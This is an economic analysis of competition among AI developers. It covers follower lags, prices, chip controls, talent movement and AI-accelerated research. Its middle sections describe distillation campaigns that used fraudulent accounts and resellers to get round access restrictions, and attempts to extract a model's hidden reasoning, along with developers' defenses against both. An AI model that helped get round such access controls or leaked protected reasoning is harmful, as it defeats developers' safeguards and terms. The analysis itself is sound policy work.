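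None of these measurements includes models that developers keep to themselves. If a leader uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it, a follower that appears to be three months behind is actually five months behind. The shorter lag is more relevant to competition over sales, because customers can't buy an unreleased model. The longer lag is more relevant if leaders use their best models to build the next ones, as Korinek and Vipra fear. But Raschka's method can overstate the lag, because it dates a follower's model from the release of its weights, and customers can sometimes use the model through the developer's own service before then.

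The followers use less training compute than the formula implies for such short lags. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that it used only about 9 percent as much training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If compute requirements halved every eight months, they would have fallen only to about 60 percent of GPT-5's level in that time.

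Z.ai fits the formula better. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai did. With a tripling frontier budget and Ho's tenfold yearly fall, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's budget should be eight or nine months behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. With the eight-month halving instead, the predicted lag would have been more than a year.

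This evidence is weak, because it comes from a single model and the uncertainty in these scores is about as large as the differences between the models. But it suggests that followers' costs fall faster than Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. The cause could be better data, skipped experiments or training on the leaders' outputs. The best open-weight model also lags the leaders by less than a typical follower does, because several companies are trying to catch up and the lag is measured only for the most successful one.

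### What a short lag is worth

Followers charge much less. Mozilla calculated in September 2026 that the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index at 60 percent of the price, and two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30 percent. AISI compared pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both could always solve, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost.

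Many developers now use open-weight models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch models, however, so its traffic is a poor guide to the whole market. Traffic at the hosting company Fireworks is better evidence. Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. This was twice what OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume had probably grown since then.

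Followers trail the leaders by more in revenue than in usage. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The difference is partly due to pricing, since a follower that charged a tenth of the leaders' price could match their volume and still earn only a tenth as much. Open weights also allow companies such as Fireworks to sell a model without necessarily paying its developer. The 10 percent figure therefore understates how much business the leaders have lost to followers' models, but it is a fair guide to how much money the followers have for research.

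At August's revenue rates, a tenth of the two American companies' total would be about $10 billion a year, shared among six firms. Anthropic alone was spending nearly twice that on R&D. Even if staying close took only a tenth of Anthropic's R&D budget, it would cost more than the six firms' average AI revenue. Some of these firms can draw on a profitable parent, such as Alibaba, and others depend on investors. DeepSeek raised its output price 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026, which may mean that its earlier prices were too low to last.

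Most buyers seem to use followers' models to supplement leaders' models. In a developer survey that Mozilla commissioned or ran with the research firm SlashData, half of the respondents used both open and closed models, and only 29 percent used open models alone. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Respondents complained more often about infrastructure costs (27 percent) and security or compliance (26 percent) than about poor performance (17 percent). Leaders may therefore keep some customers even if followers' models improve.

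Premise 3 has so far described the division of revenue fairly well. Followers were only a few months behind throughout 2026, yet the two leaders' revenue grew several times over. The more serious threat may be to the leaders' prices. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that American developers may have reached the limit of what customers will pay for the newest models.

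According to its accounts, Anthropic spent about $15 on serving paying customers and $60 on R&D for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it cut its prices to 30 percent of their current level and sold the same amount, that $100 would become $30, leaving only $15 for R&D after serving customers. It would have to sell four times as much to cover the same research. Followers with low prices could therefore reduce the number of frontier developers without reaching the frontier themselves, because they would shrink the revenue that pays for research there.

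### Followers' access to computing

Chinese developers have less capital than their American competitors, less access to advanced chips and a smaller home market to profit from, according to a June 2026 commentary in Fortune. These limits give them a reason to be efficient, but they still depend on American technology. Job advertisements from six of the leading companies show that they rely on Nvidia while exploring Chinese alternatives (Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*).

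Some Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, so they don't have to import the hardware. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a November summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips outside China entirely.

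Less frequent releases would lengthen the lag considerably, even if each new model started two months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. With a release every six months, the lag would grow to eight months before the next model arrived and would average about five. With a release every 12 months, it would reach 14 months and average eight. A developer with less computing power would probably also start further behind.

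American followers would not face this restriction. But Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was almost six months behind, even though Amazon has far more money and computing power than Moonshot. If the industry were separated, Ergo's developer would not have Amazon's resources.

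## How much followers depend on the leaders' models

Followers need computing power, but many also train their models on text that the leaders' models produce, a practice called distillation. This may help explain how Kimi K2.5 came so close to GPT-5 with an estimated 9 percent of the training compute. If distillation accounts for much of the followers' speed, the leaders could slow them down by withholding outputs, and premise 3 would be more likely to hold than the short lags suggest.

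### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model being trained the student. The developer first sends the teacher many prompts, such as math problems or programming tasks, and stores the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them.

The developer then filters what it has collected. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They used a smaller OpenAI model to translate these answers and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

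Filtering can make the training examples better than the teacher model's usual output. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of programming problem 40 percent of the time. If the developer asks for eight independent answers to each problem and tests them all, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98 percent. The student model then trains on a correct solution to nearly every problem.

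The next step is fine-tuning, which works like pretraining on a much smaller scale, with the teacher's answers as the training text. A company that owns the teacher can get more out of each example because it can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, such as "Jill" after "Jack and". A customer of a commercial service usually sees only the token that was produced.

A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, by grading the student's attempts or writing tasks for it to practice on. The student doesn't have to copy the teacher's own answers in either case. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a checklist, and that developers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

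### Permitted and forbidden teachers

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Frontier developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Anyone can also use an open-weight model as a teacher if its license allows this, as the license for DeepSeek's R1 does.

The dispute is about customers who use a company's commercial service to build a competing model. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's terms restrict this, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China, but developers there have reached it through resellers and accounts opened under false pretenses.

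Official documents sometimes blur these categories. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive license.

### What a student can learn

An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), found that student models copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters but gained little on tasks that their training examples did not cover.

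Reasoning models changed this. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on them. Separately, it trained one of the same smaller models, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen, by reinforcement learning alone, so the two methods can be compared directly. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on its first attempt.

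| Model | Competition math (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 40.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 65.9 | 71.5 |

Distillation closed 78 percent of the gap between reinforcement learning alone and the teacher model in math, 66 percent in programming and 43 percent in science. The science questions depend more on knowledge, which is probably harder to transfer with limited examples. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that surpassing the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

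A small number of good examples can improve a model a lot. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The original Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The fine-tuned model solved 15, or 17 when made to reason for longer, and the Gemini model solved 18. The fine-tuned model could hardly have learned that much mathematics from 1,000 examples, so fine-tuning must mainly have taught it to use what it already knew from pretraining. A developer without a good base model would gain much less from such examples.

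In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) asked when distillation is worth the computing it takes. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts the student's error from its size, the amount of training text and the quality of the teacher. If a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training until computing and data reach a level where ordinary training catches up. That level rises with the size of the student. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is usually better.

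Distillation is therefore worthwhile mainly for developers that can leave the cost of the teacher to someone else or spread it over many students. A follower that uses a leader's service leaves that cost to the leader. The numbers from Busbridge and colleagues do not apply directly to this case, though, because the experiments used small models and gave students the teacher's full probabilities.

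They also found that a student can outperform its teacher, and that a better teacher sometimes produces a worse student. *OpenThoughts* (Guha et al., 2025) similarly found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 had higher test scores. To surpass its teacher, a follower can keep only the best answers, combine several teachers with different strengths, and continue with reinforcement learning. These methods work best where a program can check the result, as in math and much of software engineering. For a legal strategy or a research plan, the follower may have no better judge than the teacher.

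### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mainly targeted Claude's ability to reason, code and use software tools. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

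That month OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The numbers then grew quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the counts from Anthropic's September report. These cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

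| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (millions) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 | 1,640,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 | 20,000 |

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic. They described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and said it had considerably shortened their development times. They did not publish an estimate of how much capability the companies had gained from it.

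The agencies also give dates that conflict with their list of sources. They say DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1 in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, but then the list is not evidence of how DeepSeek made the models that first surprised the industry.

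China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. In talks with US officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

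DeepSeek had already responded to earlier suspicions about R1. When *Nature* published the R1 research in September 2025, the company's researchers said they had not deliberately included synthetic data in the pretraining of the underlying model, but acknowledged that some of the web pages it trained on contained answers from OpenAI's models. A model can therefore pick up traces of a competitor's model without a deliberate effort to copy it. For the same reason, Denain and Wu give little weight to a finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude.

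I would put more trust in the claim that large-scale distillation took place than in any claim about its importance.

There is fairly strong evidence of large-scale distillation. Two competing developers and three government agencies reported it, and Chinese researchers describe the practice in their own papers. It is much harder to tell how much the followers gained from it.

Exchange counts alone don't show how much followers depend on the leaders' models. One exchange can be a score of a few words or a long worked solution, and a single programming session can involve hundreds. Some of the traffic may not have produced training data, because the US agencies say MiniMax also used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software development. A developer may also discard most of what it collects. But Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 good examples, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could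 have been more useful than MiniMax's 13 million.

The price of the exchanges also doesn't show how much they were worth. If each of MiniMax's exchanges cost five cents (an invented figure), the total would be $650,000, less than half a percent of what the company spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. Generating equally good data without Claude could have cost far more, or MiniMax might have done nearly as well by training on the outputs of an open-weight model.

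### Why copying cannot replace the leader

Suppose a new frontier model costs $10 billion in R&D and stays on sale for 12 months. After the cost of serving customers, it earns $2 billion a month until a competitor distilled from it arrives, and $0.5 billion a month after that. The leader earns $12 billion in total, a $2 billion profit, if the competitor arrives after four months, but only $9 billion, a $1 billion loss, if it arrives after two.

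The leader would probably respond by spending less on its next model. The follower would then have less to copy and would have to do more of the expensive work itself. It could not make up the difference, because its costs are low only while someone else pays for the research. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies, AsiaOne reports.

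Distillation thus gives customers cheaper alternatives without increasing the number of companies that can advance the frontier. Restrictions on distillation would raise the leader's profits. With a competitor eight months behind, the leader in the example would earn $18 billion. The extra money might support a second leader, but if Sutton's model is right, developers would spend most of it on outdoing each other.

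This argument applies fully only to a follower that cannot do without the leader's outputs. A follower that saves money by distilling could continue without them, but it would spend more or lag further behind.

### Hiding the reasoning

The leaders' main technical defense is to hide the text in which a model works through a problem and show customers only a summary. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic's own tests found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 71.8 percent when it was trained on summaries. Hiding the reasoning raised the student's failure rate by 44 percent but still left it quite capable.

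By the summer of 2026, distillers were trying to recover the hidden text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes one such effort that began in early July. OpenAI and Anthropic have since strengthened their protections. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests a 90 to 99 percent reduction in the data that distillers collect. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026).

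Cutting followers' data by 99 percent would not necessarily cut what they learn by 99 percent. A cut of that size to Alibaba's average of 1.64 million exchanges a day would still leave about 16,000 a day, 16 times Muennighoff and colleagues' whole training set. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that hiding a model's full reasoning may not be enough if a follower continues training afterwards.

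These defenses inconvenience honest customers too. O'Shei objects that businesses pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to notice when an AI agent goes wrong. Anthropic has also given up what it calls meaningful revenue, because distillers were paying for trillions of tokens.

That revenue creates a coordination problem. A developer that refuses distillers loses the revenue from them, while all the leaders benefit when followers slow down. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google's models after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their rules. The more companies there are at the frontier, the more likely it is that one of them will have models that are easy to distill. Leaders could agree on common restrictions, but an agreement among competitors to refuse customers might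 raise antitrust concerns.

Open-weight models weaken the restrictions further. Once one follower has distilled a leader's model and published its own weights, others can learn from those weights without using the leader's service, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Contracts and government action

The leaders' legal position is weaker than their terms of service suggest. Distillation is not illegal in itself. A contract binds only the customer who accepted it, and an American company may struggle to enforce one in China. US copyright law protects only works with human authors, so it offers little protection for model outputs. Suing would also be awkward for the leaders because of how they have used other people's work. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over its own use of books.

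Existing export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation in June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. In September the three US agencies advised American developers to monitor for suspicious use, share information with each other and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. The advice had no new legal force. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by mid-October the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation, and had not issued a comprehensive policy on the practice.

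The November rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies may matter more. Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, since the student model still has to be trained.

None of these limits depends on who owns the chips or the cloud. In the separated industry, cloud companies would have to serve all developers on equal terms, but developers would not have to sell their models' outputs to competitors, so a leader could keep restricting distillation as it does now.

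### Delayed release

A leader can also keep a model to itself for a while, since nobody can distill a model they cannot use. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is for safety, but it also keeps the new models' outputs away from followers. He also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, but that delay gives followers time to catch up.

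A delayed release costs the leader less if followers depend heavily on its outputs. In the earlier example, a competitor arrives after four months. Suppose the leader releases its model two months late but still replaces it on the planned date. If the competitor cannot start without the leader's outputs, it also arrives two months late. The leader still has four months without competition, and its earnings fall only from $12 billion to $11 billion. If the competitor works independently and arrives on its original date, the leader has only two months without competition and earns $8 billion.

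A leader that delays therefore loses little of its lead to a follower that depends on copying, but a lot to one that does its own research. Delay also works poorly if only one leader does it. While Anthropic pauses, followers can distill OpenAI's and Google's newest models, and customers can buy them.

### What followers contribute themselves

The best evidence that a follower can make progress independently is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek described alongside R1. DeepSeek gave its V3 base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct solutions, without first training it on worked examples from a teacher model. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The base model may have learned from some OpenAI model outputs on the web, but the reasoning ability came mostly from DeepSeek's own training. OpenAI had already shown that such models were possible,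 which must have helped DeepSeek decide what to try.

Followers have also reduced the compute needed for training. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Moonshot and its collaborators adapted a recent method of adjusting a model's parameters for use on larger models, and needed only about half the usual compute for the same result. Kimi K2.5 apparently took only about a seventh of the compute that the eight-month halving would predict. If OpenAI had no comparable method, this one would account for a factor of two in that sevenfold gap. The rest could come from distillation, other improvements or errors in the estimates.

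Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distilling its models when the article appeared in August 2026. This suggests that a company can develop models without copying, but more slowly. ByteDance is far richer than Moonshot or Z.ai, however, and a smaller company might not be able to afford the same policy.

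The new restrictions could eventually show how much distillation matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November only 64 days behind the frontier, but Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before Anthropic announced its stronger defenses in October. Models that followers release in 2027 will be a better test. If they fall further behind, it will be hard to tell how much is due to losing the leaders' outputs and how much to losing rented chips, because the two restrictions came within weeks of each other.

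## Scarce researchers and automated research

A follower that loses access to the leaders' models can still try to hire the people who build them. According to premise 4, talent widens a lead because the best researchers gather at the leading developers and newcomers cannot find enough of them elsewhere. These researchers are expensive, but they may not be out of reach, because they change employers often and have founded several of the leaders' competitors.

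### What is scarce

Published papers and open-source code explain how to train a small language model, and thousands of people can do it. Far fewer have run a project on tens of thousands of chips. Such a project needs people who can tell which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale, and who notice early when a run is going wrong. They mostly learn this by working on large projects, which few companies can afford.

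Economists call knowledge tacit if the person who has it cannot fully write it down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. It reaches a new company only when people who have it move there. The company usually needs several such people, because specialists in data, hardware and reinforcement learning each know only part of the process. Other knowledge is secret but easy to pass on. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code, which one departing researcher could remember.

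Anthropic evidently believes that knowledge of its methods would help competitors. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company has good reason to be overcautious about disclosure, so the redactions are weak evidence of how much a competitor would gain.

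### Why researchers cost so much

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta was recruiting for its new Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself, according to the news site OODA Loop. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put the company's employee costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. Altman was describing a competitor's offers, and Hale's figure is a company average, so neither figure gives the going rate for a leading researcher.

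Very large offers can still make business sense. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $19.4 billion. A researcher who made that work 1 percent more productive would be worth about $194 million a year to the company. MiniMax was spending about $190 million a year on R&D compute in 2025, so a 1 percent gain in computing efficiency there would be worth less than $2 million a year.

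By this arithmetic, pay is high mainly because research budgets are high. High pay adds to the fixed cost in premise 1. A rival with a similar budget could match it, but one with a hundredth of the budget could do so only by offering shares that might become very valuable.

Talent would be a separate barrier if even a well-funded company could not assemble a good enough team. Meta is the closest test of this. It made some of the highest offers in the industry, and at the end of 2025 it was using 84 percent as much computing as Anthropic. More than a year after the hiring drive began, Parekh still described the frontier as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Money and computing are evidently not enough to reach the very top that quickly. But xAI reached the top three on a public leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. Meta may therefore have organized its team badly, or the frontier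 may have become harder to reach since 2024.

Some researchers also turn down higher pay. OODA Loop reports that Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that he said employees were staying anyway. A competitor cannot easily buy such loyalty, though it depends on staff continuing to believe in the company.

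Established companies sometimes hire a start-up's leaders through a deal with the start-up. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot company Character.AI and rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive moved to Meta to lead a new laboratory. Such deals are more worrying for competition than high salaries are, because they can weaken a potential competitor as well as strengthen the buyer.

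### Movement between developers

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had retained 80 percent of employees two years after hiring them, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's rapid growth could explain part of that imbalance, since a company with more vacancies attracts more people.

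These data partly support premise 4, because they show talent moving to a company that later became a leader. But even Anthropic lost a fifth of its recruits within two years. At that rate, Anthropic would lose about 190 of the 950 people it had in November 2024 by late 2026. Most would not be leading researchers, but a few would be enough to take a method to a competitor.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes it easier for researchers to join or start a rival company. Since 1872 the state has refused, with narrow exceptions, to enforce noncompete agreements, which forbid such moves for some period after an employee leaves. Trade secret law still forbids departing researchers to take code or documents, but an employer cannot stop them from using their general skill and experience.

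Google DeepMind has reportedly held some of its British staff to noncompetes of up to a year. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to ten each year, much of what a researcher knew about efficient training will be out of date by the time a year-long noncompete ends.

### Laboratories founded by departing researchers

People who left OpenAI started Anthropic. Dario Amodei left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed, according to the investment research site Contrary Research. The new company could hire quickly once it had money. Its staff grew from 85 to 300 during 2023, by which time it had raised more than $7 billion (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*). OpenAI's staff roughly doubled that year, to 770. In 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round that valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI's last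 reported valuation (City AM, *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*).

So a group of researchers could leave the leader and overtake it within about five years, but that group started when frontier development was much cheaper. Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about 90 times its 2023 level, and a founding team today has to raise money on that scale.

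More recent founders had equally strong credentials. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion but released no product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised about $2 billion within months. Its first product, Tinker, helps customers fine-tune open-weight models that other developers trained. Reflection AI, whose founders came from Google DeepMind, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build its own open-weight models. Fourteen months later, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison came from Amazon rather than Reflection.

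At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, $3 billion would pay for about eight weeks of R&D. Sutskever has argued that his company's money goes further than it seems, because larger developers use so much of their computing to serve customers. But the eight-week figure already excludes the cost of serving customers, and the difference is still very large. To make up for it, a small laboratory would have to find a better method that needs less computing, which it might do.

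The newer companies also have trouble keeping their founders. Daniel Gross, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, co-founders of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The same freedom to change jobs that lets researchers start new competitors also lets the leading companies hire them away.

Chinese developers are better evidence that a newcomer can do without the leaders' former staff. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. These researchers could read American papers and use American models, but few of them can have learned large-scale training inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

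Amazon trails Moonshot, a much smaller company in Beijing, which also suggests that the necessary skill is not confined to a small group in America. Amazon may lack something that is hard to buy, but Moonshot seems to have it.

### How much research AI models already do

Much of the demand for researchers could disappear if AI models did their work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in earlier years, and that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's systems in May. Anthropic acknowledges that the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

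The company also gives Claude a standard exercise, which is to speed up the training program for a small AI model as much as possible. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. On average, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. By Hale's figure, an Anthropic employee costs the company roughly $600 an hour. But humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not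 transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

METR's tests from November 2026 show that AI models still have difficulty choosing what to work on, even as their other research skills improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. In METR's original tests, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and math, where a program can check the answers. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of them useful. Models also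 did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgment is improving. It selected 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude, had chosen an unproductive direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model that could see how each session turned out rated the AI's choice better than the human's 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview. Because the company selected moments when the human had gone wrong, the test is better for comparing models with each other than with people.

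METR tried to measure the combined effect in a study at Anthropic. It used the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which includes unreleased models, and compared progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

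Anthropic's stock market prospectus describes similar changes. Rijo reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which is roughly double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, Anthropic did not think any existing model had crossed that threshold. The company also admitted that it had previously failed to notice large increases in its research speed, and said it meant to keep humans in charge of developing frontier models.

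A company selling shares benefits when investors believe its progress is accelerating. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, critics raise similar doubts about the June report. METR's measurement is more credible because METR took no payment for the work, but outsiders cannot check the evidence that Anthropic removed.

### Fewer people and more computing

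Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study. She treats an AI model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If *a* is the usual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and *c* that of compute, doubling total progress without faster growth in compute means that algorithms have to improve at a rate of

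2(*a* + *c*) − *c* = 2*a* + *c*

This is 2.5 times the old rate if *c* is half of *a*, and three times if they are equal. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labor and the computing available for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

Tripling the rate at which algorithms improve takes nine times the labor if computing power stays the same. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then raises her estimate to about ten times because useful ideas become harder to find as research proceeds.

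Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to Cotra's result. But in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was fourfold, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat too high. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier staff survey, included in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers about productivity.

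The formula can also be used to compare developers. If two developers have equally good human staff but one has four times as much computing for experiments, that one makes algorithmic progress twice as fast. If AI agents do the labor instead, it can also run four times as many agents, so it progresses four times as fast. In this example, automation makes researchers less scarce and doubles the advantage of having more computing.

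In Sutton's model, a stronger link between research spending and quality leaves room for fewer developers. If automation raised α, the strength of that link, from 0.10 to 0.20, the maximum number of developers would fall from six to four. The size of the change is invented, but the direction follows from the assumption that developers get research labor by buying computing.

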